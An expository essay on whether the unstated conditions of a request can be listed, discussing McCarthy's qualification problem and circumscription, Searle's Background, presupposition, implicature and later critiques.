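# Whether the unstated conditions of a request can be listed: the qualification problem and Searle's Background

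## What a request leaves unsaid

When one person asks another to do something, the requester states only a small share of the conditions that must hold for the hearer to do it properly. The rest are the request's unstated conditions, which the hearer usually supplies without noticing. There are two arguments that nobody could list them all. The first is the qualification problem, which the computer scientist John McCarthy met when he tried to write common sense down in logic. He found that no practicable list contained everything an ordinary action depends on. The second comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that words determine what would count as obeying them only against a "Background" of human capacities and practices. The question also matters in practice because people now make requests to language models, AI systems that learn from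 large amounts of text how to continue it and are usually trained further to follow instructions.

Searle gives the example of a customer in a restaurant who says, speaking literally, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." The customer takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to the customer's house or workplace, that the steak will not arrive petrified or encased in concrete, and that nobody will stuff it into the customer's pockets or spread it over the customer's head. None of these conditions is in the sentence, but there is nothing wrong with the order. It is unambiguous, and a more careful speaker would have used much the same words.

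A request is a speech act, something a person does by saying words and meaning them, as with a promise or an apology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of such an act from its force. "Shut the door!", "Is the door shut?" and "The door is shut" have the same content, that the door is shut, but the speaker does something different with it in each. Someone who makes a request wants the hearer to make the content true. Someone who gives a command has the same aim but speaks from a position of authority. That difference matters little here, and "order" will refer to ordering in a restaurant.

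A request's conditions of satisfaction are what must be the case for it to count as obeyed, just as a statement's are what must be the case for it to count as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the two differ with a story that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman sends her husband shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If both lists have "butter" but there is margarine in the cart, the husband has bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective has written the wrong word. A request works like the husband's list, in that the world has to come to match it.

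The steak order's conditions of satisfaction include more than a steak with fried potatoes reaching the customer. In *The limits of expressibility*, Recanati (2002) argues that if the steak turns up at the customer's house in a block of concrete, the waiter has not obeyed the order at all. The unstated conditions therefore help determine what counts as obeying the order, not just what counts as good service. The order is entirely literal, with no hint or second meaning, but its conditions of satisfaction still depend on things nobody said.

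Acero (2006), in *Searle y el significado literal*, disputes that the words leave concrete open and finds Searle's way of setting up the example forced. People learn to say "Bring me a ..." by going to restaurants and seeing what happens there, and part of what they learn is not to expect concrete. If the meaning of an expression is its use, as Acero holds following Wittgenstein, then the sentence as customers use it never had room for the strange cases. The alternatives to an order are the other dishes on the menu or eating nothing. This is a fair complaint about literal meaning, but the condition is still unstated. The customer did not say "no concrete", and a waiter who had never learned how ordering works would not know to leave it out. Acero places the conditions in what a competent speaker learns, which leaves open whether anyone could write that down.

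### Three kinds of unstated condition

Some unstated conditions settle what counts as having done the thing. Dumping a steak on a customer's head gets it to the customer, but that is not what anyone means by bringing a meal. Searle gives two clearer examples. Someone told to cut the grass stabs it with a knife, and someone told to cut the cake runs over it with a lawn mower. In an ordinary sense, neither did exactly what the speaker asked. Yet "cut" seems to mean the same thing in both orders. An advertiser could say that one machine cuts grass, cake, cloth and skin, but adding "and salaries" would turn the sentence into a bad joke. Acero is not persuaded by this test, since he can imagine situations in which such a mixed sentence would be quite reasonable. But even if "cut" has a few more senses than Searle allows, it would need a great many to cover every object people cut and every way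 they expect it to be cut.

Other conditions, called preconditions, must hold for the request to be carried out at all. The kitchen must have a steak, the stove must light, and the waiter must be able to get from the kitchen to the table. The customer also relies on many conditions. Searle notes that a person who wants to eat out needs to believe that there are restaurants nearby, that they sell meals at certain hours and for certain amounts of money, and so on more or less indefinitely. When a precondition fails, nobody has misunderstood the request. The waiter comes back and says there is no steak left.

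A request also leaves unsaid what the hearer must not do to fulfill it. Suppose the kitchen has run out of steak, and the waiter quietly takes one from the plate of a diner who has gone to take a phone call. The customer gets a hot steak with fried potatoes, on a plate, at the right table, so the result matches the order. But the waiter did not carry out the order properly, and most customers would be appalled to find out. Conditions like this have little to do with steak. A ban on theft applies to nearly every request, which is probably why people hardly ever mention it.

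The waiter can check a precondition by looking in the fridge, but he can't find out there that the meal goes on the table and not in a pocket, or that other people's dinners are off limits.

The borders between the kinds are not sharp. A waiter who brings the steak after three hours could be said to have failed to bring it or to have brought it badly. The lawn mower case is also open to argument. Searle considers the view that any way of cutting counts as cutting, so the person with the mower did cut the cake and merely defied everyone's expectations about how. He credits the idea to Recanati, who told Searle that he did not hold it himself. On that view, using the mower breaks a rule about what not to do while carrying out the request, and what counts as cutting is a much simpler matter. Searle rejects the view, but either way the speaker has left unsaid something the hearer has to know.

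### Presupposition and implicature

Linguists and philosophers have studied two other kinds of unsaid content closely, and both are easy to confuse with unstated conditions.

A presupposition is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted by using a particular word or construction. A standard example is the verb "stop" in "John has stopped smoking", which takes for granted that John used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the usual test, which is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and check whether the presupposition remains. "John hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has John stopped smoking?" both still suggest that he used to smoke. The steak order has no such presupposition about concrete. "Don't bring me a steak" doesn't suggest anything about concrete, because no word in the order introduced the subject. Recanati makes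 the same distinction, saying that a sentence articulates its presuppositions but not the background assumptions Searle has in mind.

Preconditions are harder to separate from presuppositions. Roberts and Simons argue in *Preconditions, Presupposition and Projection* that what speakers take for granted with verbs like "stop" is simply a precondition of the kind of event the verb names. Nobody can stop smoking without having smoked, just as nobody can fall off a ladder without having been on it. On their view, people know this because they know how the world works, not because they have learned a special fact about the verb. If so, some presuppositions are also preconditions. A waiter can carry a steak encased in concrete to a table, however, so the absence of concrete is not a precondition of bringing a steak but part of what counts as serving a meal.

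The other related idea is conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) for what a speaker gets across without saying it and the hearer can work out. A stranded driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought both were at least possible. The driver can work this out from the words, the situation and the assumption that the passer-by is trying to help. Grice requires that such reasoning be available, even if in practice the hearer understands without going through it.

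An unstated condition such as "no concrete" differs from an implicature in what happens when the unsaid thing turns out false. If the garage is shut, the passer-by's statement that there is a garage round the corner is still true, but if the steak comes in concrete, the waiter has not obeyed the order. Cancellation, a common test for implicature, does not separate the two. A speaker can cancel an implicature (the passer-by might add "though it may be shut by now"), but a customer can lift many unstated conditions too, for instance by asking the restaurant to send the meal home. Grice comes closer to unstated conditions when he turns from talk to other kinds of cooperation and remarks that a cook who needs a spoon does not expect a trick one made of rubber. The cook has an expectation about the help itself and is not conveying a message about rubber.

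### What "it cannot be spelled out" may mean

Someone who says that nobody can spell out a request's unstated conditions may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The mildest claim is that the list is too long to be practical. Chess has finitely many possible positions, so in principle a complete list of them exists, but nobody is going to write it out. Perhaps the conditions on a steak dinner are also finite, but too numerous for a customer to list when ordering.

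A stronger claim is that no finite list of conditions is complete. Searle makes this claim about the customer ordering a steak, who could keep adding conditions without ever blocking every misreading.

The last claim is that statements cannot capture some of what the hearer needs. Searle makes a separate point about the steak order: each addition is itself open to different interpretations. If the customer adds "on a plate", the waiter still has to know what counts as being on a plate, and whether a steak glued to the underside would do. If every clarifying sentence needs something else to settle its interpretation, something other than a sentence must eventually settle it. Searle thinks this consists of abilities and know-how, such as knowing how to walk, for which nobody taught him rules as they did for baseball.

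The worries about length and completeness come from AI planning, the study of how a machine can choose a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. The worry that some of what a hearer needs cannot be stated comes from the philosophy of language, although Searle also claims that any list of conditions would be incomplete, as the steak passage shows.

These claims need separate arguments, because a list can be impossible to complete even if every item can be stated. No finite list contains all the even numbers, for example, but any even number can go on a list. The steak order looks similar. Searle could state the condition "not in concrete", and Recanati thinks Searle's position allows any given assumption to be stated, though not all of them at once. Conversely, a waiter might need only ten statements plus a knack for carrying plates. The list of statements would then be short and complete,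 but it would not be enough without the knack.

Nobody could finish listing the even numbers, but the rule "start at two and keep adding two" generates all of them. So an argument that lists always fall short doesn't show that no rule can be given. A rule for the steak might be "serve the meal in the normal way", which is short and excludes the concrete, the pockets and every odd case that nobody has thought of yet. But while someone can follow "keep adding two" without ever having come across the number 4,718, "the normal way" works only for someone who already knows how restaurants serve meals and so doesn't need the rule.

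A rule with more content does better. "Put the food in front of the customer in a state in which the customer can eat it straight away" rules out the concrete, the petrified steak and the delivery to the house, and a newcomer to restaurants could apply most of it. But it permits serving a steak stolen from the next table, and it gives the wrong result for a customer who wants to take the meal home. One could revise the rule to handle such cases, and the revised version would cover far more cases than a list of the same length. Searle would not regard this as progress towards writing down the Background. He says that the Background is "emphatically not a system of rules", because people can interpret and apply a rule only if they already have the relevant capacities. That objection would apply to a single short rule as much as to an endless list, so counting the conditions that a customer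 leaves out cannot establish it.

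## The qualification problem, and defaults in place of a list

McCarthy came to the problem through artificial intelligence, not through the study of requests. In 1960 he proposed a program with common sense, which would store what it knew as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deducing what it should do. Somebody had to write those sentences, including the ones about what an ordinary action needs in order to succeed. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars), and these must be unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding qualifications until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still be able to think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

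McCarthy had made the same point earlier, in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He starts from a rule that most people would accept: if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, the boat travels to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. The rule is false as stated, because the boat may leak or have no oars. If we amend it to exclude these cases, a critic can demand a further condition, that no passing hawk has hit the exhaust stack of a diesel boat with a cow turd. Nobody had thought of that condition before. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), McCarthy concluded that a condition no one has ever heard of can hardly be part of everybody's common sense, and that artificial intelligence should not depend on somebody finding all such conditions and putting them in a database.

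Checking the conditions one by one doesn't solve the problem either. In another of McCarthy's examples, a driver starts a car without first making sure that there is no potato in the tail pipe. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, points out that even a driver who checks the pipe cannot be sure it will stay clear while they walk to the front of the car.

### The dunce at the river

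McCarthy's fullest illustration is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a dunce, who suggests crossing by the bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude a bridge. The questioner rules out bridges, and the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When the questioner gives up and explains the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

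The dunce's complaint is logically fair, because nothing in a translation of the puzzle into logical sentences excludes a bridge. One could add a sentence saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, but McCarthy regards this as cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it. He suspects that the only version that rules out every such objection would amount to giving the solver the mathematical form of the problem. In that form, three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and the task is to get from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings. Whoever poses the problem this way has already done the part of the thinking that McCarthy wanted to understand.

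McCarthy's unfinished 1972 memo, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, also mentions the bridge. It describes two people who face the same problem. One meets the missionaries at the river, is asked for advice, and would naturally want to know whether there was a bridge. The other is reading a puzzle and would dismiss that question as against the spirit of the puzzle. The adviser might also have to consider what the cannibals want, whereas the puzzle reader can move them back and forth like chess pieces. So almost the same words come with different unstated conditions, depending on why someone says them.

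None of this proves that the list of conditions is infinite. McCarthy's evidence is only that people keep finding gaps in the lists they write, and he adds that "we are not willing to delimit in advance" what might stop a boat. The gaps are easy enough to fill once someone notices them. The hawk, for example, went into a sentence as soon as someone thought of it.

### What stays the same and what else changes

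In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith distinguish the qualification problem from two others that are easily confused with it. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged, and the ramification problem is the difficulty of stating everything it changes, including indirect effects. The qualification problem concerns what must hold for the action to work.

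Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts under the floor, one of which already has a plant standing on it. Suppose someone asks a helper to move a chest onto the other duct. The qualification problem concerns whether the helper can move the chest. The frame problem concerns what stays the same when the chest moves. It is obvious to a person that the television will stay on its shelf, but a program that works by deduction needs a premise to infer this, and it needs others for the plant, the bookcase and everything else in the room. Moving the chest also makes the room stuffy, because both ducts are now covered. This is a ramification, and the person who asked may not have wanted it. A helper can therefore check every precondition of a request and still do something unwelcome.

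In 1977 McCarthy suspected that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem, though he admitted that nobody had fully worked this out. His suspicion is understandable, because "the television stays where it is unless something moves it" has the same form as "the boat can cross unless something prevents it".

### Why deduction needs the whole list

Deduction is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a sentence q follows from a set of facts F, and G contains everything in F, then q also follows from G, because every premise used in a proof of q from F is also in G.

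Suppose a program has the rule that a boat takes people across a river, and deduces from it that the missionaries can cross. Someone then adds the fact that the boat has a large hole in it. The program can still deduce that the missionaries can cross, because the new fact doesn't invalidate the old proof. To prevent this, whoever wrote the rule would have to add the condition that the boat has no hole. But then the program can't deduce that anyone can cross until it has established that there is no hole. The same goes for oars, rowlocks, sea monsters and hawks. The rule must cover everything that might overturn the conclusion, and the program must settle all of it before it can conclude that the missionaries can cross.

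People manage without a complete list of conditions. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a lecture, McCarthy describes someone who knows that an acquaintance has a car and decides to ask for a ride. The person drops the idea on learning that the car is being repaired, then takes it up again on learning that it will be ready in half an hour. The news of the repair does not contradict anything the person knew before, yet it removes a conclusion. Such reasoning is called nonmonotonic. A default is a conclusion that someone draws because nothing they know counts against it, and withdraws if they learn something that does. Philosophers were studying this kind of reasoning by the 1950s under the name "defeasible". AI researchers rediscovered it in the early 1980s without knowing the philosophers' work, as John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning*.

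The words "unless something prevents it" do not solve the problem on their own for a program that can only deduce. The amended rule means little more than that a boat can cross unless it can't, and the program would still have to prove that nothing prevents the crossing. To avoid this, it needs a rule that lets it assume that nothing does.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's rule, called circumscription, lets a program conjecture that the only things with a given property are those that the known facts require to have it. The facts of the puzzle don't require a bridge, so the program can correctly conjecture that there is none. But if it applied the rule to everything, it would also wrongly conjecture that there are no oars, because the puzzle doesn't mention them either.

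McCarthy avoids this by having the program minimise obstacles. It starts from the common knowledge that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it, and conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts. Nobody has to mention oars, because a lack of oars would be an obstacle and the facts don't imply one. This requires treating obstacles as things in their own right, which some philosophers may dislike. McCarthy replies that English speakers already talk this way, as when they say that there is something else wrong with the boat besides the leak. He challenges anyone to express that in logic without treating obstacles as things.

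The formal rule is a template, or schema, which gives a different sentence for each way of filling it in:

(F(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". P is the property to be kept as small as possible, such as being an obstacle. F is a single long sentence containing all the facts under consideration, including whatever they imply about P. (McCarthy writes A instead of F, but A will shortly be the name of a block.) Φ, the Greek letter phi, stands for any property tried in place of P, and F(Φ) is F with every P replaced by Φ.

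The part before the main arrow therefore sets two tests. Φ must meet all the requirements that the facts place on P, and everything with the property Φ must also have P. If Φ passes both tests, the part after the arrow says that everything with P also has Φ, so the two properties cover exactly the same things. This means that no property narrower than P can meet those requirements.

In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. Φ passes both tests, so the schema gives the conclusion that A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone then adds that D is a block, Φ doesn't fit the new facts and the conclusion no longer follows, although nobody has withdrawn any of the original facts.

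### "Put A on B"

McCarthy goes on to apply the rule to moving blocks. His own example moves block A onto block C, but it works equally well for the request "Put A on B". The central axiom is this:

∀x ∀y ∀s ((∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)))

Here ¬ means "not", and s is a situation, the state of the world at some moment. The action of moving x onto y is written move(x, y), and result(move(x, y), s) is the situation produced by taking that action in s. The axiom means that if nothing prevents the move, x will be on y afterwards.

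Three further axioms each describe one kind of obstacle to the move. If x or y is not a block, the obstacle NONBLOCK prevents the move. If something is on top of x or y, the obstacle COVERED prevents it. If x is too heavy, its weight prevents it.

Suppose A and B are blocks side by side on a table, and nothing is recorded as being on either. The program circumscribes the property of preventing this particular move. Any candidate for Φ must be true of NONBLOCK if A or B is not a block, true of COVERED if either has something on it, and true of A's weight if A is too heavy. It must also be true only of things that prevent the move.

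To show that there are no obstacles, the program tries a Φ that is true of nothing. This Φ meets the schema's conditions if A and B are blocks, both are clear, and A is not too heavy. The facts include that A and B are blocks. Another circumscription yields the conjecture that the only things resting on other things are the ones on record, and from this the program infers that both blocks are clear. It can treat weight the same way, assuming that the facts would show it if A were too heavy. With every condition met, the schema implies that nothing prevents the move, so by the central axiom A will be on B.

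Then somebody mentions that the last user of the blocks glued A to the table. The program receives one new rule, that glue prevents moving whatever it holds down, and one new fact, that glue holds A down. Any candidate for Φ must now be true of the glue, so the empty candidate fails. The narrowest remaining candidate is true only of the glue, so the glue is the only obstacle. The program can no longer show that nothing prevents the move, and it has to withdraw the conclusion that A will end up on B. The central axiom has not changed. If the program had received only the rule about glue, with no reason to think there was any on A, the original conclusion would have stood.

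The axiom covers only moves that nothing prevents, so it leaves open what happens if someone tugs at a glued block, and the program does not conclude that the move will fail. The block might stay where it is or come away with a piece of the table.

### The bird cage

A default helps a hearer decide whether an action will work, but McCarthy also saw it as an agreement between people about what one has to mention. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), he gives the example of a customer who hires a builder to make a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, and a judge won't accept the excuse that nobody said the bird could fly. If the builder does put a top on, and the customer complains that this wasted money because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have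 said that the bird couldn't fly.

The top is one of the conditions that settle what counts as having done the job, like the absence of concrete around Searle's steak. It is not a precondition, because a builder can make a cage without one. It also doesn't need a separate convention. A builder who assumes by default that the bird can fly, and who knows what cages are for, can work out that the cage needs a top, along with other unstated conditions, such as that the gaps between the bars should be narrower than the bird.

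The convention also determines who must speak. A customer with a penguin has to mention it, since the customer is the one who knows about it, while a customer with a canary doesn't need to say anything. McCarthy notes that the convention does not even require most birds to fly. If nearly all the customers in a town kept penguins, they would have to keep saying so, but builders would still make the right cages. McCarthy (1988), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and Natural Language*, prefers a convention to a judgement of probability for this reason, because what a hearer may infer then depends less on the odds in each case.

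He sees signs of the same arrangement in grammar. "I am going to dinner now, but I will return to the office afterwards" would be just as true with "and" in place of "but". The speaker uses "but" to stop the listener from drawing a likely conclusion from the first half, presumably that the speaker has finished work for the day.

A convention of this kind works only between people who share it, and it covers only what the speaker knows. The customer can be expected to mention that the bird is a penguin, but not a crack in the cage wire that nobody has seen.

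### What someone has to write down first

The program that moved block A depended on someone having told it what could prevent the move. It checked for the three kinds of obstacle it had been given and found no sign of them. If nobody had told it about glue, it would have reached the same conclusion even with A glued in place. McCarthy acknowledges that whether the conjecture is true depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements.

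Defaults still involve a list of obstacles, but they use it differently. Under a deductive rule, the program must rule out every obstacle on the list before acting. Under a default, it can ignore each obstacle until some fact indicates that the obstacle applies, and anyone can add another without rewriting the rule. This helps because a hearer can act without first checking the whole list. It helps less with the hawk, or any other obstacle that nobody has thought of.

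Ginsberg and Smith divide the qualification problem into three difficulties: a program's language may be unable to express some obstacle, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and there may be too many to check. They set the first difficulty aside. A default cannot solve it, because a program with no term for glue cannot be told that A is glued.

Even simple obstacles multiply quickly. Among 100 separate blocks, each block cannot move to the 99 places the others occupy, which makes 9,900 obstacles to record. Obstacles also have exceptions. If a bar joins blocks A and B like a dumbbell, and someone wants to push A to where B is, B looks like an obstacle but will move out of the way along with A. If a third block, C, is where B would have to go, the move is impossible again. A list of individual obstacles needs a new clause for each of these cases.

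Ginsberg and Smith replace most of these conditions with one general truth about the world, that two things cannot be in the same place at once. Their program works out what the world would be like after the move and then checks whether this truth still holds. This one sentence replaces thousands, and it handles the dumbbells correctly. But they found that a general truth doesn't always settle whether an action will succeed. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, yet if a driver turns the key with a potato in the tail pipe, the engine may fail to start, or it may start and blow the potato out. A potato in the nozzle of the space shuttle would certainly not keep it on the ground. So for every action, somebody still has to mark which general truths can block it.

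Somebody must also choose what to minimise. In his 1984 paper McCarthy sets up axioms under which birds normally fly, ostriches and penguins normally don't, and the program keeps the number of abnormal things to a minimum. If the program may adjust only which things are abnormal and which can fly, the results are sensible. If it may also adjust which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it can eliminate abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. Mentioning a particular canary and a particular ostrich prevents this. McCarthy proposed storing instructions about what to minimise alongside the facts, an idea he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory".

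How far to trust the result depends on the setting. McCarthy thinks that circumscription works as a rule of inference for puzzles. By convention, a puzzle contains nothing relevant except what its author mentions or what follows from that and common sense, so the solver may conclude outright that there is no bridge. Someone who met these six people at a real river should treat the same result as a hypothesis and check for a bridge. A request lies between the two. It is closer to a puzzle when the customer has a duty to mention that the bird is a penguin, since the builder may then take silence as information. But the builder can infer very little from the customer's silence about things the customer doesn't know.

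### When one action gets in the way of another

A request with two steps can fail in a different way. Suppose the request is "Put A on B, then put B on C", and nobody can move a block that has something on top of it. Anyone can see that carrying out the first step makes the second impossible, because A is then on top of B.

Circumscription does not give this answer. A model is a way the world could be that makes all the stated facts true. A conclusion follows by circumscription only if it holds in every minimal model, meaning every model in which nothing has the minimised property unless it has to. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, describes the result, which he credits to his colleague Vladimir Lifschitz. In one minimal model, A goes onto B as expected, and an obstacle stops the second move. In another, the first move fails for no reason, so B stays clear and goes onto C. Each model has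 one obstacle, so circumscription rules out neither, and a program can conclude only that one of the two moves will fail.

McCarthy saw that no treatment of the models would help as long as the axioms treated the two steps alike. "If the first move succeeds, the second fails" is logically equivalent to "one of the two moves fails", which doesn't specify which move fails. One remedy is to give earlier actions priority, so that the program assumes step one succeeds before it considers step two. McCarthy thought this would be enough for programs of limited scope, but he wanted something more general because people sometimes reason from the present back to the past.

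Thielscher gave a causal account. In his version, someone puts a potato into a car's tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Minimising obstacles across the whole story again permits a perverse reading, in which the potato is mysteriously too heavy to lift and the car therefore starts. He fixes this by treating "something abnormal prevents this action" as a fact that can change over time, like the position of a block. The program assumes that this fact is false at the start of the story but makes no such assumption about later times. After the start, the fact changes only if something causes it to.

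At first there is no potato in the pipe, the pipe is clear, the potato is light enough to lift, and nothing prevents either action. The direct effect of putting the potato in is that there is a potato in the pipe. This blocks the pipe, which makes the engine impossible to start. The failure to start has a cause within the story, so it does not count as an abnormality. The perverse reading requires a potato that can't be lifted from the beginning, which does count, so the program selects the sensible reading.

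The method also handles uncertainty, where assuming the best at every moment would lead to mistakes. Thielscher imagines parking in a neighbourhood known for a tail pipe marauder, who may or may not block the car's tail pipe while the driver is away. His program derives neither that the car will start afterwards nor that it won't. If a car doesn't start although its tail pipe is clear and its tank is full, the program can infer that either the battery or the engine is at fault.

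But that last inference works only because someone has given the program a list of everything that can stop the car from starting: a clogged pipe, an empty tank, a low battery or an engine problem. Thielscher describes such a list as complete to the best of the agent's knowledge, and he allows for its being wrong. Sometimes a car won't start even though nothing on the list is to blame, and a minute later it starts. He calls these cases "miraculous" and lets the program accept them only when nothing on its list explains the failure. The program can use causality to predict the obstacles its own actions will create, but it would still have to treat the hawk as a miracle.

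### Probabilities instead of defaults

An obvious alternative to conjecture is to use probabilities and say that there is probably no bridge and that the boat probably has oars. McCarthy had several answers to this proposal, some better than others.

In 1980 McCarthy objected that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to the cannibal story as a whole, so the probability of a bridge given the rest of the story means little. This is unlikely to worry anyone who uses probabilities to express degrees of belief, since they can estimate the chance of a bridge near an unfamiliar stretch of river. His better point is that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of possibilities such as a sea monster, and most people never think of them. Nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of, so something has to produce the normal reading before probabilities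 can be assigned.

McCarthy is more conciliatory in the 1984 paper. He writes that probabilities would be fine if one had the numbers, but often nobody does, and the general chance that a bird can fly may have little bearing on a particular bird. He suggests that one can even read a default as a very coarse statement of probability, which treats the chance that a bird cannot fly as infinitely small. If the bird turns out to be a penguin, the chance that it can fly becomes infinitely small instead, until someone learns of a rare condition that would let it fly. Defaults read this way do not weigh evidence. McCarthy accepts this and recommends circumscription for cases where the information allows a snap decision.

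A default in this form also does not depend on what is at stake. Someone rowing alone across a warm pond may reasonably assume that the boat is sound, but someone taking six small children across a cold river should check for a leak, even if the boat is the same and a leak is no more likely. McCarthy allows that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on a conjecture, but he does not work out when it should. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, comes closer by describing defaults as preferences for making particular assumptions. He compares them to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose, whether or not the evidence is strong. On this view, making an assumption is an action, and whether to make it depends on the likely consequences as well as the facts. That seems the more useful description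 for a hearer deciding whether to act on a request or ask a question first.

### McDermott's critique

Doyle was replying to Drew McDermott, with whom he had devised one of the first nonmonotonic logics in 1980. By 1986 McDermott had lost faith in the project of writing down in logic what people know before deciding how any program will use it, and his essay *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published in 1987, attacked it. The project makes sense if much of thinking is deduction, because then the sentences alone determine much of what a thinker should conclude. McDermott came to believe that they don't, because "very few interesting inferences are deductions." In one of his examples, someone sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there. The facts don't entail the explanation, however natural it is.

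McDermott considered several defences of the programme, including nonmonotonic reasoning, and rejected them. The case of the two moves shows what worried him. People had designed these logics to produce common-sense conclusions, but when they tried them on a short story, the logics produced different ones. Computation was also a problem. In McDermott and Doyle's logic, drawing a default means showing that it is consistent with everything else one believes, and no general procedure can do that. Circumscription has a similar weakness, since somebody has to think of a suitable Φ for the schema.

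McCarthy distinguished McDermott from "the long term opponents of rationalism", among whom he counted Searle and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human know-how does not consist of facts. In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he agreed that inferring what happened to the soda cup takes more than deduction, but thought it takes deduction too. He also conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know independently of its use, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. He conceded nothing about defaults. Formal work on them was less than ten years old, and within months of McDermott's essay his own group had found two ways of dealing with one of its main counterexamples, which had the same structure as the two moves.

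*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a short note from McCarthy's files, puts the qualification problem first in its list of difficulties, but offers a good reply to the remark about deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. That person does not deduce this, but it became possible to treat it as a deduction once mathematicians had done the groundwork. The same could happen with boats and blocks, though the note expects many years of slow progress first.

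McDermott's doubts count against a way of building machines, but much less against the default as a description of what people do with requests. The judge in the bird cage case doesn't need a consistency proof to decide who should have spoken. But the doubts do bear on whether anyone can finish writing down the background facts and the kinds of obstacle, a job that circumscription leaves undone. McCarthy had hopes for this but no results. He remarked that the only real way to beat the logicists would be to find a much better method that was not just logic in disguise. Language models, which learn about boats from text rather than axioms, are the obvious candidate, although they too can miss a precondition or invent one.

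## Searle's thesis of the Background

McCarthy hoped that someone could eventually write down what people know about boats and birds, even if the work took many years. Searle came to think that much of what people rely on is not knowledge of that sort, so writing down more facts would never capture it. In 1978, when he was arguing about the meaning of sentences, he still described what speakers leave unsaid as a set of assumptions. By 1983 he had decided that "assumption" was the wrong word, and several of the difficulties in his thesis come from that change.

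### Literal meaning and the null context

Searle attacked the view that a sentence's words and grammar give it a literal meaning, and that this meaning determines its conditions of satisfaction whatever the context. The view allows that an ambiguous sentence has several literal meanings. It also allows that words like "this" and "now" depend on who is speaking and when, but a speaker of English knows from the word "now" itself that the time of speaking matters. Once a hearer has settled these points, nothing else about the context should affect what would make the sentence true or, if it is an order, what would count as obeying it.

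In *Literal meaning*, Searle (1978) rejected only part of this. In the opening pages, which he reprinted in a 1979 collection, he attacked the claim that a sentence has its literal meaning even in a "null context" (no context at all). He still thought that sentences have literal meanings and that these depend on words and grammar. But he argued that, for a large class of sentences, the literal meaning determines conditions of satisfaction only relative to assumptions that no part of the sentence expresses. To show this, he kept the words the same, changed something about the world or about what people do, and asked whether the conditions of satisfaction stayed the same.

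### The cat, the hamburger and the turf

Searle considers the sentence "The cat is on the mat", assuming everyone agrees which cat, mat and time it is about. On earth, the sentence is true if the cat is touching the mat's upper side and the mat is holding it up. Searle then imagines the same cat and mat touching in the same way but floating in outer space, far from any gravity. One could just as well say that the mat is on the cat, because neither is above the other. Removing only gravity leaves the sentence without clear truth conditions, although the sentence doesn't mention gravity and few people have it in mind when they talk about cats.

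Searle also answers the objection that "on" refers to gravity in the way that "now" refers to a time. He imagines travellers strapped into a spaceship, watching pairs of cats and mats drift past the window. From their seats, either the cat or the mat is on top. If one traveller asks which it is this time and the other answers "The cat is on the mat", the answer is literal and clear, even though there is no gravity. "On" might then need only a direction that counts as up. But Searle also imagines a cat and a mat hanging from invisible wires, so that they touch but the cat puts no weight on the mat. Everyone knows which way is up, yet it is still hard to say whether the cat is on the mat. Each repair to the meaning of "on" handles the case that prompted it but fails in the next one.

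Searle moves from statements to orders with the example of a hamburger. A customer orders one and specifies how well done it should be, along with the ketchup, mustard and relish. The kitchen gets all of this right but delivers the hamburger inside a large block of solid plastic that nobody could open without a jackhammer. Searle is inclined to say that nobody has obeyed the order. The steak in concrete is a later version of the same case. Physics works as usual in the hamburger case, so the customer must be relying on something about restaurants and eating, and the instructions about relish show that a more detailed order need not come any closer to stating it. The word "hamburger" doesn't rule out the plastic either, since a curator at a museum of fast food might order one in the same words and be delighted with the block.

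In *The Background of Meaning*, Searle (1980) compares the orders "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". He holds the verb and its literal meaning fixed and varies the object. What counts as obeying the order changes with the object, and Searle attributes the difference to people's practices of cutting grass and cutting cakes.

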